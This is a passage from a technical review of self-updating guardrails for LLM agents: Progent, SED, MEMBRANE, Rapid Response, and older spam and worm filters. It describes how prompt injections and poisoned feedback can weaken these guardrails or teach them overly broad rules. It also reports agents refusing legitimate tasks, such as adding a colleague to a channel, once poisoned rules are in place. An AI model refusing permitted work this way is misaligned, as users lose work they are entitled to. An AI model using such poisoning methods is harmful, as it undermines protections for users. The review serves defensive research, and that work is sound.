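In the 2026 revision, Shi and colleagues tested a partly different set of attacks, which included AgentVigil, an automated search for effective injections. They concluded that adaptive attacks "can only marginally increase the ASR". "Marginally" fits the overall rate in the bottom row of the 2025 table, which the worst attack raised from 2.2% to 4.0%, but not the banking results, where the general request raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 18. The overall rate stayed low partly because the same request never succeeded in travel, where the standard injection had succeeded 8 times.

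The average over four suites is irrelevant to an attacker who is after bank payments, and an attacker can use different text in each suite. Choosing the most successful text for each suite would give 39 successes out of 629, or 6.2%, nearly three times the rate for the standard injection. This slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because some of the highest figures will be high by chance.

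It is hard to say how much of this is due to chance. The percentages match whole numbers of attack cases, which suggests that each case was run once, and LLM behavior varies between runs. The rise in travel, from 8 successes to 14 when the text named tools, could easily be noise. The rise in banking is harder to dismiss as noise, although its 144 cases reuse only 9 injected goals and so are not independent. There is also no obvious reason why a general request should work in banking and a specific one in travel. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* repeats each configuration five times, and the Progent attacks need to be repeated in the same way.

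The 12.5% success rate in banking is also higher than the 9.7% for the frozen policy, so updating may have been worse than not updating on that suite once the attacker asked for permissions. But this compares separate runs, and the difference between 18 and 14 successes is too small to be conclusive. The two policies were also tested on different texts, since the frozen policy received only the standard injection. A fair test would send the general request to the frozen policy too. That policy can't grant the request, but the extra words might still make the agent more or less likely to obey the injection. The figures do show that updating, which had prevented 10 attacks in banking, can't be relied on to give the same protection when an attacker writes text aimed at the policy model.

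### What stopping the updates would achieve

An attacker who stopped every update would turn the guardrail into its frozen version, so the frozen results estimate how much an attacker who otherwise uses the standard injection would gain by doing this. With GPT-4o, the overall ASR would rise from 2.2% to 3.8%, and in banking from 2.8% to 9.7%. In Slack, the main harm would be that the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks. With an injection present, it completed the user's task in 62 of 105 cases with updates and 41 without them. With Llama as the policy model, stopping the updates would help the user, since the frozen policy was far safer.

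The text that discouraged updating fell far short of this result in banking, where its ASR was zero, possibly because the LLM that decides whether to update doesn't see the new tool result. The hostile text could therefore influence only the drafting of the new policy. It may also have distracted the agent from the rest of the injection. In Slack, the agent completed the user's task in 55 cases, compared with 62 with normal updating and 41 with none, so the text may have prevented a few useful updates. This was only one hand-written text, and a better one could come closer to the figures for the frozen policy, so those figures are the safer basis for planning.

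None of the three texts is designed to make the policy too strict. Overall task completion under attack stayed between 61% and 66% with all of them, but this is little evidence of what would happen if an attacker wanted the supplier's invoice blocked. Needless narrowing is therefore still untested, although 94% of updates in the 2026 revision narrowed the policy.

### Four settings for the approver

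The 2026 revision compares four ways of handling updates, with GPT-4o as the agent and the policy model.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny expansions | Take effect | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all | Take effect | Take effect | 1.0% |
| Human review | Take effect | A person decides | 0% |

Approving everything was both safer and more useful than a fixed policy, as it had been with GPT-4o in 2025. Denying expansions was a little safer still, but it stops the agent from completing any task that needs permissions missing from the initial policy, which would have included most of the six extra Slack tasks in the 2025 results. This hardly matters for an agent whose users specify their tasks fully, so denying expansions is the sensible default for such an agent.

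Only 6% of updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that human review would require little effort. But the number of interruptions also depends on how many updates a task needs. The general rules in these experiments permitted common read-only tools in every task, which made many expansions unnecessary. In the human-review setting, a person checks the opening policy as well as each expansion, so every task needs at least one review.

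The 0% is also partly due to how the reviewer worked. Shi and colleagues assumed a person with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. This person also removed unsuitable rules from the opening policy, so the result isn't due solely to the review of expansions. More importantly, rejecting malicious addresses requires the reviewer to recognise them. Whoever plays the reviewer in a benchmark can know which account belongs to the attacker, but a user with an invoice sees a request to permit a $480 payment to an account number that he or she has probably never memorised.

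A test with a simulated reviewer can't measure how often real users would approve a malicious request or refuse a legitimate one. It also leaves out fatigue: in ordinary use, almost every request to expand permissions would be legitimate, and someone who has approved fifty in a row may not read the next one carefully. The setting that approves everything gives a rough estimate of what would happen if users stopped reading the requests, but only for the attacks tested. Estimating where real users fall between 0% and that figure would take an experiment with real users.

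### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of December 2026. The GPT-4o snapshot in the 2025 version dates from August 2024, and the newest policy model in its frozen comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. In the 2025 version, with GPT-4o writing the policy, Progent also reduced the ASR for two other agents, from 7.2% to 1.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 34.2% to 3.5% for o3-mini. The 2026 revision adds Claude Sonnet 4, for which the ASR fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

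Other researchers have since tested Progent with newer agents, but apparently not with a 2026 model writing and updating the policy. The AutoDojo experiments cover five main agent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on the banking, Slack and travel suites. In every reported result, Ma and colleagues kept GPT-4o as Progent's policy model to stay faithful to the original design. Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Their automated attack, which rewrites injections after seeing which ones succeed, reached an ASR of 7.7% with GPT-4o mini as the agent. They regard this as a lower bound because they used a different policy model while developing the injections. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place, so the attack didn't specifically target the update step, and the experiments didn't include a frozen version of Progent for comparison.

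The standard test is also less informative for newer agents. In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the standard injection in only 0.3% of cases without any guardrail, so even a guardrail that did nothing would appear highly effective on that model.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also includes a comparison with Progent, but it replays recorded tool calls against policies that Progent's developers had released or *Agent-Sentry*'s researchers had prepared. The comparison therefore can't show how an LLM would update a policy in response to hostile text.

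A more serious doubt is whether the results hold on other tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more open-ended tasks on GitHub, in online shops and in daily life, such as following a colleague's emailed instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, most of the defences it compares keep task completion under attack above 50% on AgentDojo, but completion drops sharply on the new tasks. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *ROPE* that, with no attack, GPT-4o mini completed 6.7% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with Progent and 46.7% without a guardrail. A fixed policy can't fully explain the low completion rate, because completion was also below 7% for both agents in the AutoDojo tests, where GPT-4o updated the policy at run time.

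The ROPE experiments also include attacks that spread one goal over several steps, with harmless-looking explanations in between. On AgentDojo tasks, these attacks succeeded against Progent in 8.7% of cases with GPT-4o mini and 15.1% with Qwen3-235B, compared with about 70% for each model without a guardrail. Those rates are much lower, but still well above 1%. The comparisons come from overlapping teams whose members also developed DRIFT and ROPE, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in Progent, and researchers without a competing system should repeat the tests.

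ROPE keeps its policy fixed during a task instead of updating it. At the start, an LLM decides from the user's request which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a payee. The agent can then use new values from those sources without a policy change. On AgentDyn, again with GPT-4o mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks with an ASR of 0.3%. Its fixed policy did much better there than the one that an LLM kept rewriting.

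ROPE failed on a task very similar to the invoice example. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written, and ROPE refused the payment even though there was no attack. Across both benchmarks and all the agents they tested, Ma and colleagues found 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked a call without any attack. In 83 of them, the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

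## Experiments on guardrails that remember past attacks

A bad update to a permission policy lasts only until the task ends, but a guardrail with a memory applies what it learned in one task to later ones. A single bad update can therefore affect people who had nothing to do with the attack. The most direct test of this risk is the attack on Self-Evolving Defense (SED) that Noor and Jiang published in November 2026, two months after SED itself. They found that SED could recognise an attack correctly and still learn a rule from it that blocked legitimate work.

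### How SED turns an attack into a rule

SED leaves the agent's weights alone. It changes the rules in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before each task. In the design by Le and colleagues, this takes four steps:

1. When a task is over, the judge (an LLM) reads the record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, it describes the harm and how it came about. SED stores nothing from harmless tasks or refusals.
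2. The synthesizer, also an LLM, turns the harmful episode into at most three rules. Each rule states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
3. The organizer places each rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. A rule unlike any stored one starts a new branch. Otherwise an LLM may merge it with an existing rule, place it above one, or add it to a group of related rules and rewrite their parent to cover the whole group.
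4. Before the next task, the retriever selects up to three rules whose text best matches the user's request, adds the general rules above them, and puts them all in the system prompt.

SED therefore learns only from attacks that succeed, and it relies mainly on the agent to apply the rules.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and an initially empty memory, SED lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%. DRIFT, the best of the four other defences tested, lowered it to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 89.7% of user tasks both with SED and with no defence. Under attack, SED raised task completion from 44.4% to 87.9%.

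The headline result may depend on information that an operator wouldn't have. Noor and Jiang found that the released code for the AgentDojo experiment decides which episodes enter the memory by using the benchmark's checker, which has the ground truth on whether an attack succeeded. If the published figures came from that code, they are for SED with a write gate that makes no mistakes. In their own experiments, they used SED's judge as the write gate instead.

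### One successful injection as the poison

The attacker in Noor and Jiang's study can't write to SED's memory and can only hide an instruction in content that the agent will read in AgentDojo's Slack workspace. The instruction tells the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. If the agent obeys, the judge correctly marks the episode as harmful, and the synthesizer writes a rule. The attack works if that rule also covers membership changes that users want.

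The agent was a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the judge and the synthesizer. Noor and Jiang compared three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent completed all five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and all four unrelated Slack tasks. It also obeyed the injection in all six user tasks where they planted it.
- With clean SED, the memory had already learned from one ordinary injection that had nothing to do with membership.
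- With poisoned SED, the memory had also learned from one successful membership injection.

Clean SED is the right control because any memory of an attack might make an agent more cautious. Comparing poisoned SED with an agent without memory would have mixed that effect with the effect of the poison. Noor and Jiang froze each memory after building it, then ran the tasks ten times.

With clean SED, the agent completed the legitimate membership tasks in 50 of 50 attempts. With poisoned SED, it completed 18 of 50, and each of the ten repetitions included at least one refusal. It still completed every unrelated task, and an average over all tasks tends to hide such narrow damage.

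The poisoned guardrail also kept blocking the original injection, which succeeded in 0 of 60 attempts. The true success rate could be as high as about 6%, and the attempts reused the same six user tasks, but the result rules out a collapse in protection.

Poisoning reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, but the size of the reduction is less certain. After poisoning, the agent completed 36% of these tasks in the main batch, 52% in a second batch of ten repetitions, and 27% in a pilot with three repetitions. Noor and Jiang had set the models to their least random setting, but the hosted models' outputs still varied. In both larger batches, every poisoned repetition fell below the clean result.

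A single episode caused all the damage, and further membership injections didn't make the rule any broader. A limit on how many episodes one source can contribute to the memory would therefore not have stopped this attack.

The rule also stayed in memory during later harmless use. Completion of the legitimate tasks recovered to roughly 60–65% as harmless episodes accumulated, but the agent still had trouble when a user asked it to add several people at once. The organizer has no operation that deletes a rule outright. SED can revise a rule with a poor success record, but this may not help, because a rule that causes refusals will have an excellent record if it counts as successful whenever no harm follows.

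### Why a correct verdict produced a wrong rule

In the poisoned episode, the agent followed an instruction in outside content and added someone to a private channel. Only the source of the instruction made this an attack. A rule against all membership changes would have prevented the harm just as well as a rule against changes requested in outside content, so the episode alone gives the synthesizer no reason to prefer the narrower rule. Episodes in which a user asked the agent to add a colleague would have provided that reason, but SED discards harmless episodes.

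Le and colleagues instruct the synthesizer to write specific rules, and it often does. In a later batch of ten poisoned repetitions, it proposed 25 rules, of which 15 already took account of who had made the request and the other ten were too broad. A few broad rules can do a lot of damage, because the agent may refuse a request because of one rule even when the prompt also contains a better one.

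*OEP* (2026) describes a related attack on agents that learn their tasks from experience. The attacker supplies experiences that are correct in an unusual case, and the agent turns them into general rules that fail elsewhere. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded more than half the time across several domains. Overgeneralization is therefore a wider problem with systems that write rules from a few cases, not just those that write security rules.

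No one has tested whether one fraudulent payment would teach SED to block a supplier's real invoices. Noor and Jiang checked whether agents in AgentDojo's banking suite would obey an injection that added a payee, but they ran their main poisoning experiments only on Slack membership.

### Agents that resist the injection

The attack can't start unless the agent obeys the injection. Nemotron obeyed in 7 of 8 attempts on Slack and all 8 in banking, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b obeyed in 7 of 8 on Slack and 6 of 8 in banking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed in 8 attempts on each suite. Noor and Jiang also describe DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as resistant on both suites, but they give figures only for banking, where it obeyed in 0 of 16 attempts. With these three models as the agent, SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

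The poisoning also affected gpt-oss-120b, but less consistently, because the synthesizer sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. Noor and Jiang counted only two legitimate tasks for this agent, since it often failed the others even without poisoning. After poisoning, it completed 44% of its attempts at those two. Ten repetitions of two tasks can only give multiples of 5%, so this figure must come from a different number of attempts. The result is better evidence that the effect isn't limited to Nemotron than of how large the effect is.

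An agent's resistance protects SED's memory only until one injection succeeds. Eight failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 32%. Even at a 2% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr and colleagues' results also suggest that injections tuned to a particular agent would succeed more often than the fixed ones in this screen.

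Against fixed injection attacks, operators have most reason to install SED in front of a susceptible agent, which is also the kind of agent an attacker needs to poison SED. Le and colleagues left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of their comparison on fixed attacks because few of these attacks succeeded against either model, even without a defence.

### Five attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to subvert SED more directly. They call all five of these attempts integrity attacks.

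| Method | What the attacker hoped for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored injection | The synthesizer copies the attacker's instructions into a rule | It wrote a defensive rule without them (number of trials not given) |
| Memory dilution | Added entries crowd out a useful rule | The retriever still ranked the useful rule highly (number of trials not given) |
| Organizer manipulation | The organizer combines related rules into an unsafe one | It kept or strengthened the protection (number of trials not given) |
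| Forged receipts | The judge believes a false record of a harmful action | It was fooled in 0 of 10 cases |
| Harm split into steps | The judge overlooks harm spread over several innocent-looking steps | It found the harm in 3 of 3 cases |

The forged receipts matter most for the poisoning attack. They included fake audit logs and system notices claiming that harm had already happened. If the judge had accepted them as evidence, an attacker could have poisoned SED without getting the agent to do anything, and the resistance of GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 would not have prevented this. The judge did detect real harmful actions in the control cases, so it wasn't ignoring all evidence of harm.

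An attacker could prevent an update by splitting the harm into steps, since SED learns nothing from an episode that the judge considers harmless. Three cases are too few to show that this can't work. Even the ten forged receipts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%, and there is no count for the other three methods. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the only judge used, and a weaker judge might be easier to deceive.

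### Over-restriction with no attacker

The judge can also poison the memory by mistake. In controlled tests with no attack, Noor and Jiang found that it sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. The synthesizer could then turn the mistake into a rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

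In Le and colleagues' own tests, SED learned 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in harmful and harmless versions. When an agent was given these rules for separate harmless tasks, its average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it refused 5.1% of the tasks, compared with none before. When SED also continued to learn during the harmless tasks, the score was slightly lower still, at 63.1%, even though nobody was attacking. The judge had objected to steps that looked harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the new rules then blocked similar tasks.

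Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, describe another guardrail that writes rules after successful jailbreaks. Each rule concerns a method of attack, such as nested role-play, so it can cover requests on many subjects. The system applies no rules to a request that its classifier labels harmless, and at most two to any other. Hu and Hooi report that over-refusal did not increase as the memory grew, but they acknowledge that mistakes by the classifier and the harm detector can still occasionally cause the system to refuse harmless requests.

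### Storing what to allow alongside what to block

MEMBRANE, the guardrail by Choi and colleagues, pairs each blocking condition with similar requests that should be allowed, which is meant to keep it from blocking harmless requests. For example, an entry about weapons might block requests for operational detail presented as fiction or research, but allow discussion of defensive safety measures.

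MEMBRANE learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and the other a harmless counterpart. If the guardrail allows the harmful request or refuses the harmless one, an LLM decides whether to create, revise or delete an entry in the guardrail's memory. Another LLM call writes the content, and ordinary code rejects entries that are malformed or nearly identical to existing ones. When a new request arrives, the guardrail retrieves related entries, an LLM called the critic discards those that don't apply, and a guard model decides whether to allow the request before it reaches the protected model.

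The harmless half of each pair greatly reduces false refusals. On AgentHarm, the full system refused 6.3% of harmless tasks. Without learning from pairs, it refused 26.2%, and its ASR rose slightly, from 25.9% to 28.3%. Removing the paired conditions from the entries raised false refusals to 20.5% but lowered the ASR to 19.4%.

Choi and colleagues also tested how much MEMBRANE gains from learning during use. They prepared its memory with five kinds of jailbreak, then sent it a stream of requests using a sixth, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. MEMBRANE had to decide on each request before learning from it. The verdicts it learned from came from an LLM in a different model family, and replacing them with the correct labels made little difference on HarmBench. The table shows averages over the six jailbreaks, each held out in turn.

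| Benchmark | ASR, frozen | ASR, learning | False refusals, frozen | False refusals, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 23.5% | 12.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| AgentHarm | 43.6% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 13.8% |

The combined F1 score rose by more than the margin of error on 11 of the 12 streams, and false refusals also rose on 11 of the 12. Choi and colleagues argue that learning moved an overly permissive guardrail towards the balance that fuller preparation would have given it. Most of the final false refusal rates are indeed close to those of the fully prepared system.

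Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. F1 gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, but most real traffic is harmless. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the AgentHarm averages would mean blocking about 24 more harmful requests in every 10,000 and refusing more than 700 more harmless ones. The refusal figure is too high for ordinary traffic, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks call for the same kinds of action as its harmful ones, but it may be realistic for an agent that does such work every day.

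The pairs are also easier to obtain in a benchmark than in deployment. AgentHarm includes harmless counterparts, and an LLM wrote the ones for HarmBench in advance. A deployed guardrail would need to produce a good counterpart for every new attack, a problem Choi and colleagues leave for future work.

### Poisoning MEMBRANE

Choi and colleagues tested two ways to poison the memory. In one, the attacker controls the feedback that MEMBRANE learns from, but every false lesson has to pass through the normal learning process. In the other, the attacker writes entries directly into the memory. Some false entries presented harmless requests as harmful, to cause refusals, and others presented harmful requests as harmless, to let them through. Choi and colleagues tested these two aims in separate experiments on HarmBench, each with its own clean baseline.

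| Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | False refusals when aiming for refusals | ASR when aiming for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean baseline) | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Normal learning process | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Normal learning process | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writing | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct writing | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, entries down-weighted | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
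| Direct writing, entries down-weighted | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

None of the attacks had much effect on ASR. The percentages fit a test of 240 requests, so the rise in ASR from 2.1% to 2.5% would be one extra success. The rise in false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% would be 11 extra refusals, which could still be chance, but the increase to 32.1% is far too large to be chance. As with SED, the attacks that worked caused refusals. Even the false lessons meant to let harmful requests through raised false refusals, from 5.0% to 9.2% at a poisoning rate of 20% through the normal process.

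The false entries had limited influence partly because MEMBRANE seldom used them. False entries from the normal process made up at most 7.5% of retrieved entries, and the critic removed at least a third of them. Choi and colleagues also point out that the guard model uses an entry only as context for its decision and can disregard it.

These figures do not show that MEMBRANE would withstand Noor and Jiang's attack. Choi and colleagues' attacker falsifies the feedback, so the false lessons may conflict with correct ones already in memory. Noor and Jiang's attacker instead supplies a real attack with a correct label and relies on the guardrail to generalise badly from it. Their test also measured the damage to one kind of task, whereas the HarmBench figures are averages over many subjects. MEMBRANE's paired entries should help against this attack, but only if the harmless counterpart covers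 the kind of request that the guardrail would otherwise wrongly block. For example, a counterpart about reading messages would not protect requests to add a colleague.

### Weighting entries by where they came from

The last two rows of the table show the effect of giving unvetted entries less weight. MEMBRANE multiplies each entry's similarity to the request by a weight, normally 1, and ranks the entries by the result. Choi and colleagues gave the directly written entries a weight of 0.1, and the guardrail stopped retrieving them altogether.

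This result is unsurprising given how entries are scored. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and two texts with nothing in common in the system's numerical representation score about 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, even a perfect match scores only 0.1, so almost any entry with full weight ranks above it. In a well-stocked memory, down-weighting an entry on this scale amounts to removing it. That is a good defence if the system can tell which entries are unvetted. But entries written through the normal learning process always receive full weight, so down-weighting doesn't reduce the 15.4% in the table or stop an attack like Noor and Jiang's.

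*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies the same principle to the general memory of an AI assistant. The system records which channel each item came from and uses that record to determine what the item may be used for, but it doesn't try to keep injected text out of storage. With GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini, it stored the injected memory in 38.0% and 57.6% of attacks, but retrieved it for the request the attacker was targeting in 1.1% and 2.8%, compared with 30.2% and 55.7% with no defence.

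A guardrail's memory is harder than an assistant's to protect by excluding untrusted text. An assistant can usually do without instructions from a stranger's web page, but a guardrail learns from the strangers who attack it, so it would have nothing left to learn from if it ignored all hostile text. The origin of an episode can justify a closer look at the resulting rule, but it can't show whether the rule is too broad.

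### Two repairs for SED

Noor and Jiang tested two fixes that apply when SED writes a rule. One, which they took from MEMBRANE, gives the synthesizer a matched harmless example along with the harmful episode. A person has to choose the harmless example.

The other is an automatic check for proposed rules that are too broad. An LLM writes eight legitimate requests involving the same kind of action as the attack, without seeing the tasks used in the evaluation. A rule fails if it would block these requests, or if it forbids an action, such as adding a member, regardless of who asked. The synthesizer then has up to two chances to narrow the rule, which must still detect the original attack. Spam filter researchers had earlier used a similar idea, testing an update on held-out mail before accepting it.

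The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks that each agent completed.

| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the breadth check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

Both repairs clearly help, and the original injection still failed in all 60 attempts with either of them. It is unclear which is better, because they differ by only three attempts out of 50 on Nemotron (82% versus 88%) and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. Noor and Jiang suggest that the breadth check may produce more precise rules that gpt-oss-120b is less able to apply, but they did not test this.

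The breadth check is more practical than a matched example because nobody needs to select an example for each attack. It also seems to cover more cases, since one example can show that adding a colleague is acceptable without showing that adding five is. On Nemotron, the agent could add several people at once in 8 of 10 repetitions with the breadth check, but in only 3 of 10 with the single matched example.

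The check may have succeeded partly because it was built around this particular attack. Its fixed test looks for rules about adding, inviting and granting access, and the LLM writes requests to add one person, add several, invite a colleague or invite an outsider. The evaluation measures these same actions. A version for payments would need its own tests, and how well it would work is unknown.

### What remains unrepaired

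Neither repair brought the agent back to 100%, partly because some rules stay too broad. The check narrowed nine of the ten broad rules it found. When it fails to narrow a rule enough, SED stores the narrowest version that still detects the attack, which protects the operator but blocks some legitimate work. Holding the rule back for a person to review would be safer for users, but the same attack might succeed again in the meantime.

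Other failures occurred even though the rule was right. Noor and Jiang found cases where the rule explicitly allowed requests from the user, but the agent refused one anyway because it closely resembled the attack. Better wording is not certain to fix this, since SED depends on the agent to interpret the rules. Noor and Jiang suggest testing how a new rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently. That would catch more mistakes than reading the rule, but it would require running the agent on a set of legitimate tasks after every update.

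The repairs may also enable an integrity attack. Both encourage SED to write exceptions for requests that come from the user, and an attacker could try to make hostile text look like such a request. The 60 failed attempts don't show whether this would work, because they repeated the original injection rather than trying to exploit the exceptions. An attacker could similarly target MEMBRANE's descriptions of what to allow. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard model's instructions and writes entries to exploit those descriptions.

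An attacker might also interfere with the breadth check. The LLM that writes the legitimate requests bases them on the proposed rule and the attack, so hostile text could influence which requests it writes. If it left out the kind of request that the attacker wanted to block, a broad rule could pass that part of the check. This is an inference from the design, and Noor and Jiang report no test of it.

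*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from an even wider range of sources. It regularly searches the web for jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to its memory, selecting datasets partly by popularity. The adaptive attackers in the paper's tests try to evade detection, so the results don't show what would happen if someone published a popular dataset that labeled ordinary requests as jailbreaks.

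An operator can avoid all of these attacks during use by finishing the learning beforehand. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has a guardrail and an automated attacker learn from each other on 65 pairs of harmful and harmless goals, then freezes the guardrail. Each lesson includes the conditions under which it doesn't apply, so that one successful attack won't lead to broad refusals. On the paper's own benchmark, where the attacker reads every refusal and adapts to it, the frozen guardrail lowered the ASR from 78.4% to 14.1%, averaged over three agents. Those agents still completed more than 85% of legitimate tasks when there was no attack. An attacker can't poison the frozen memory, but the guardrail can't learn from new attacks until the operator trains and releases another version.

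## Experiments on classifiers retrained on captured attacks

A retrained classifier's training data includes harmless examples, which a memory of rules lacks. These examples can help correct a false pattern learned from captured attacks. Long before LLMs, researchers tested how much protection they give, first on network traffic and then on email.

### Worm signatures and spam filters, 2006 to 2008

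A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one vulnerable computer to the next. Polygraph, a research system, used captured copies of a worm to generate a signature to block it. One version looked for byte patterns that every captured copy contained and blocked any traffic that contained all of them. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm's author could mislead this version. The author adds useless patterns to the worm so that they end up in the signature. Once the signature is in use, new copies of the worm leave out one of these patterns and no longer match. After the system captures one of the new copies and corrects the signature, the worm drops another pattern. With 400 useless patterns, the system has to capture 400 copies before its signature works.

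Newsome and colleagues modelled the cost of this delay for a worm that picks addresses at random. If the system monitors L addresses and needs s copies to produce a working signature, the share of vulnerable computers infected by then is approximately

1 − e^(−s/L)

With 1,000 monitored addresses, a system that needs 5 copies of the worm stops it after it has infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, while a system that needs 400 copies stops it after 33%. The model assumes that each new signature reaches every computer instantly, so a real outbreak would probably spread further. Every captured copy was a real worm with the correct label. The attack has much the same effect as stopping the updates, although the system keeps updating throughout.

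A different attack worked on another version of Polygraph, which weighed statistical evidence from each pattern. The worm carries patterns typical of one kind of legitimate traffic, so the system must either block that traffic or miss the worm. Capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could attack a spam filter the same way, using a profession's jargon or phrases from job offers.

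Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. SpamBayes learned a score for each word from labelled mail and combined the scores to label new messages as spam, legitimate or unsure. The experiments assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack email entered the training data correctly labelled as spam.

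One attack aimed to make the filter useless by sending spam with a huge vocabulary, so that ordinary words looked more like signs of spam after retraining. With 101 such emails, or 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker supplied far more than 1% of the words, because each email was enormous. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail together.

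Another attack targets a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid and sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use. In one test, the attacker guessed each word of the target message with a probability of one half and sent 100 emails to a mailbox of 5,000. The filter misclassified the target about a third of the time. A fraudster who wanted a guardrail to block a supplier's invoice would be in a similar position, since invoices from one supplier tend to look alike.

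### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues also tested a write gate for training data called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message, they trained the filter on a sample of 20 messages, once with the new message and once without it, and compared the two versions on 50 other messages. They averaged the results over five random samples. Each of the large-vocabulary emails reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4 at most. With a threshold between these values, RONI rejected every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

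RONI failed against the emails aimed at a single message. These emails mainly affect a message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing the filter on old mail may not reveal the effect. The breadth check that Noor and Jiang added to SED has an advantage here, because an LLM writes new legitimate requests to suit each proposed rule.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes other weaknesses of RONI. RONI needs a sizeable set of messages known to be clean, and the number of filters to train grows with the number of messages to check. It also examines messages one at a time, so an attacker can spread the damage over many messages that each do little harm. The paper tests a version that measures the effect on one particular input, but the operator must already know which input the classifier got wrong.

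Careful labelling doesn't remove the problem either. In the same paper, the researchers attacked an Android malware detector that takes its labels from commercial antivirus products, which the attacker doesn't control. They added features of a malicious app to harmless ones, so that the detector would learn to treat those features as harmless. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals the antivirus products still labelled harmless, 89% were labelled harmless too.

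Another common defence removes unusual examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned examples to evade several such filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Many earlier attacks, designed without these filters in mind, failed against them. The emails RONI caught were not written to evade it, so its perfect score may not hold against emails that are.

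### How Rapid Response works

Fixed classifiers for LLMs miss new attacks too. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% to 50% after three kinds of jailbreak had disguised them.

Rapid Response, the method by Peng and colleagues, retrains the classifier in four steps:

1. A jailbreak gets past the classifier, and a later review of the model's answers finds it.
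2. An LLM, here called the variant writer, summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new jailbreaks in the same style that ask for other harmful things.
3. The operator retrains the classifier on the captured jailbreaks, the variants and a set of harmless queries. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT.
4. The operator adjusts the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate close to its previous level, and puts the new version into service.

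Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, with Llama Guard 2 protecting three different models. After the system had seen one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new jailbreaks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified kinds. Most of this reduction depended on the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the captured examples, the average success rate over both sets of jailbreaks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each kind. The choice of LLM to write the variants mattered less, although using the strongest instead of the weakest still reduced successful attacks by about 40%.

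Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues measured them on WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training queries, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain the small increase. A classifier retrained on WildChat queries may refuse harmless queries from other sources more often.

### How variants multiply an attacker's influence

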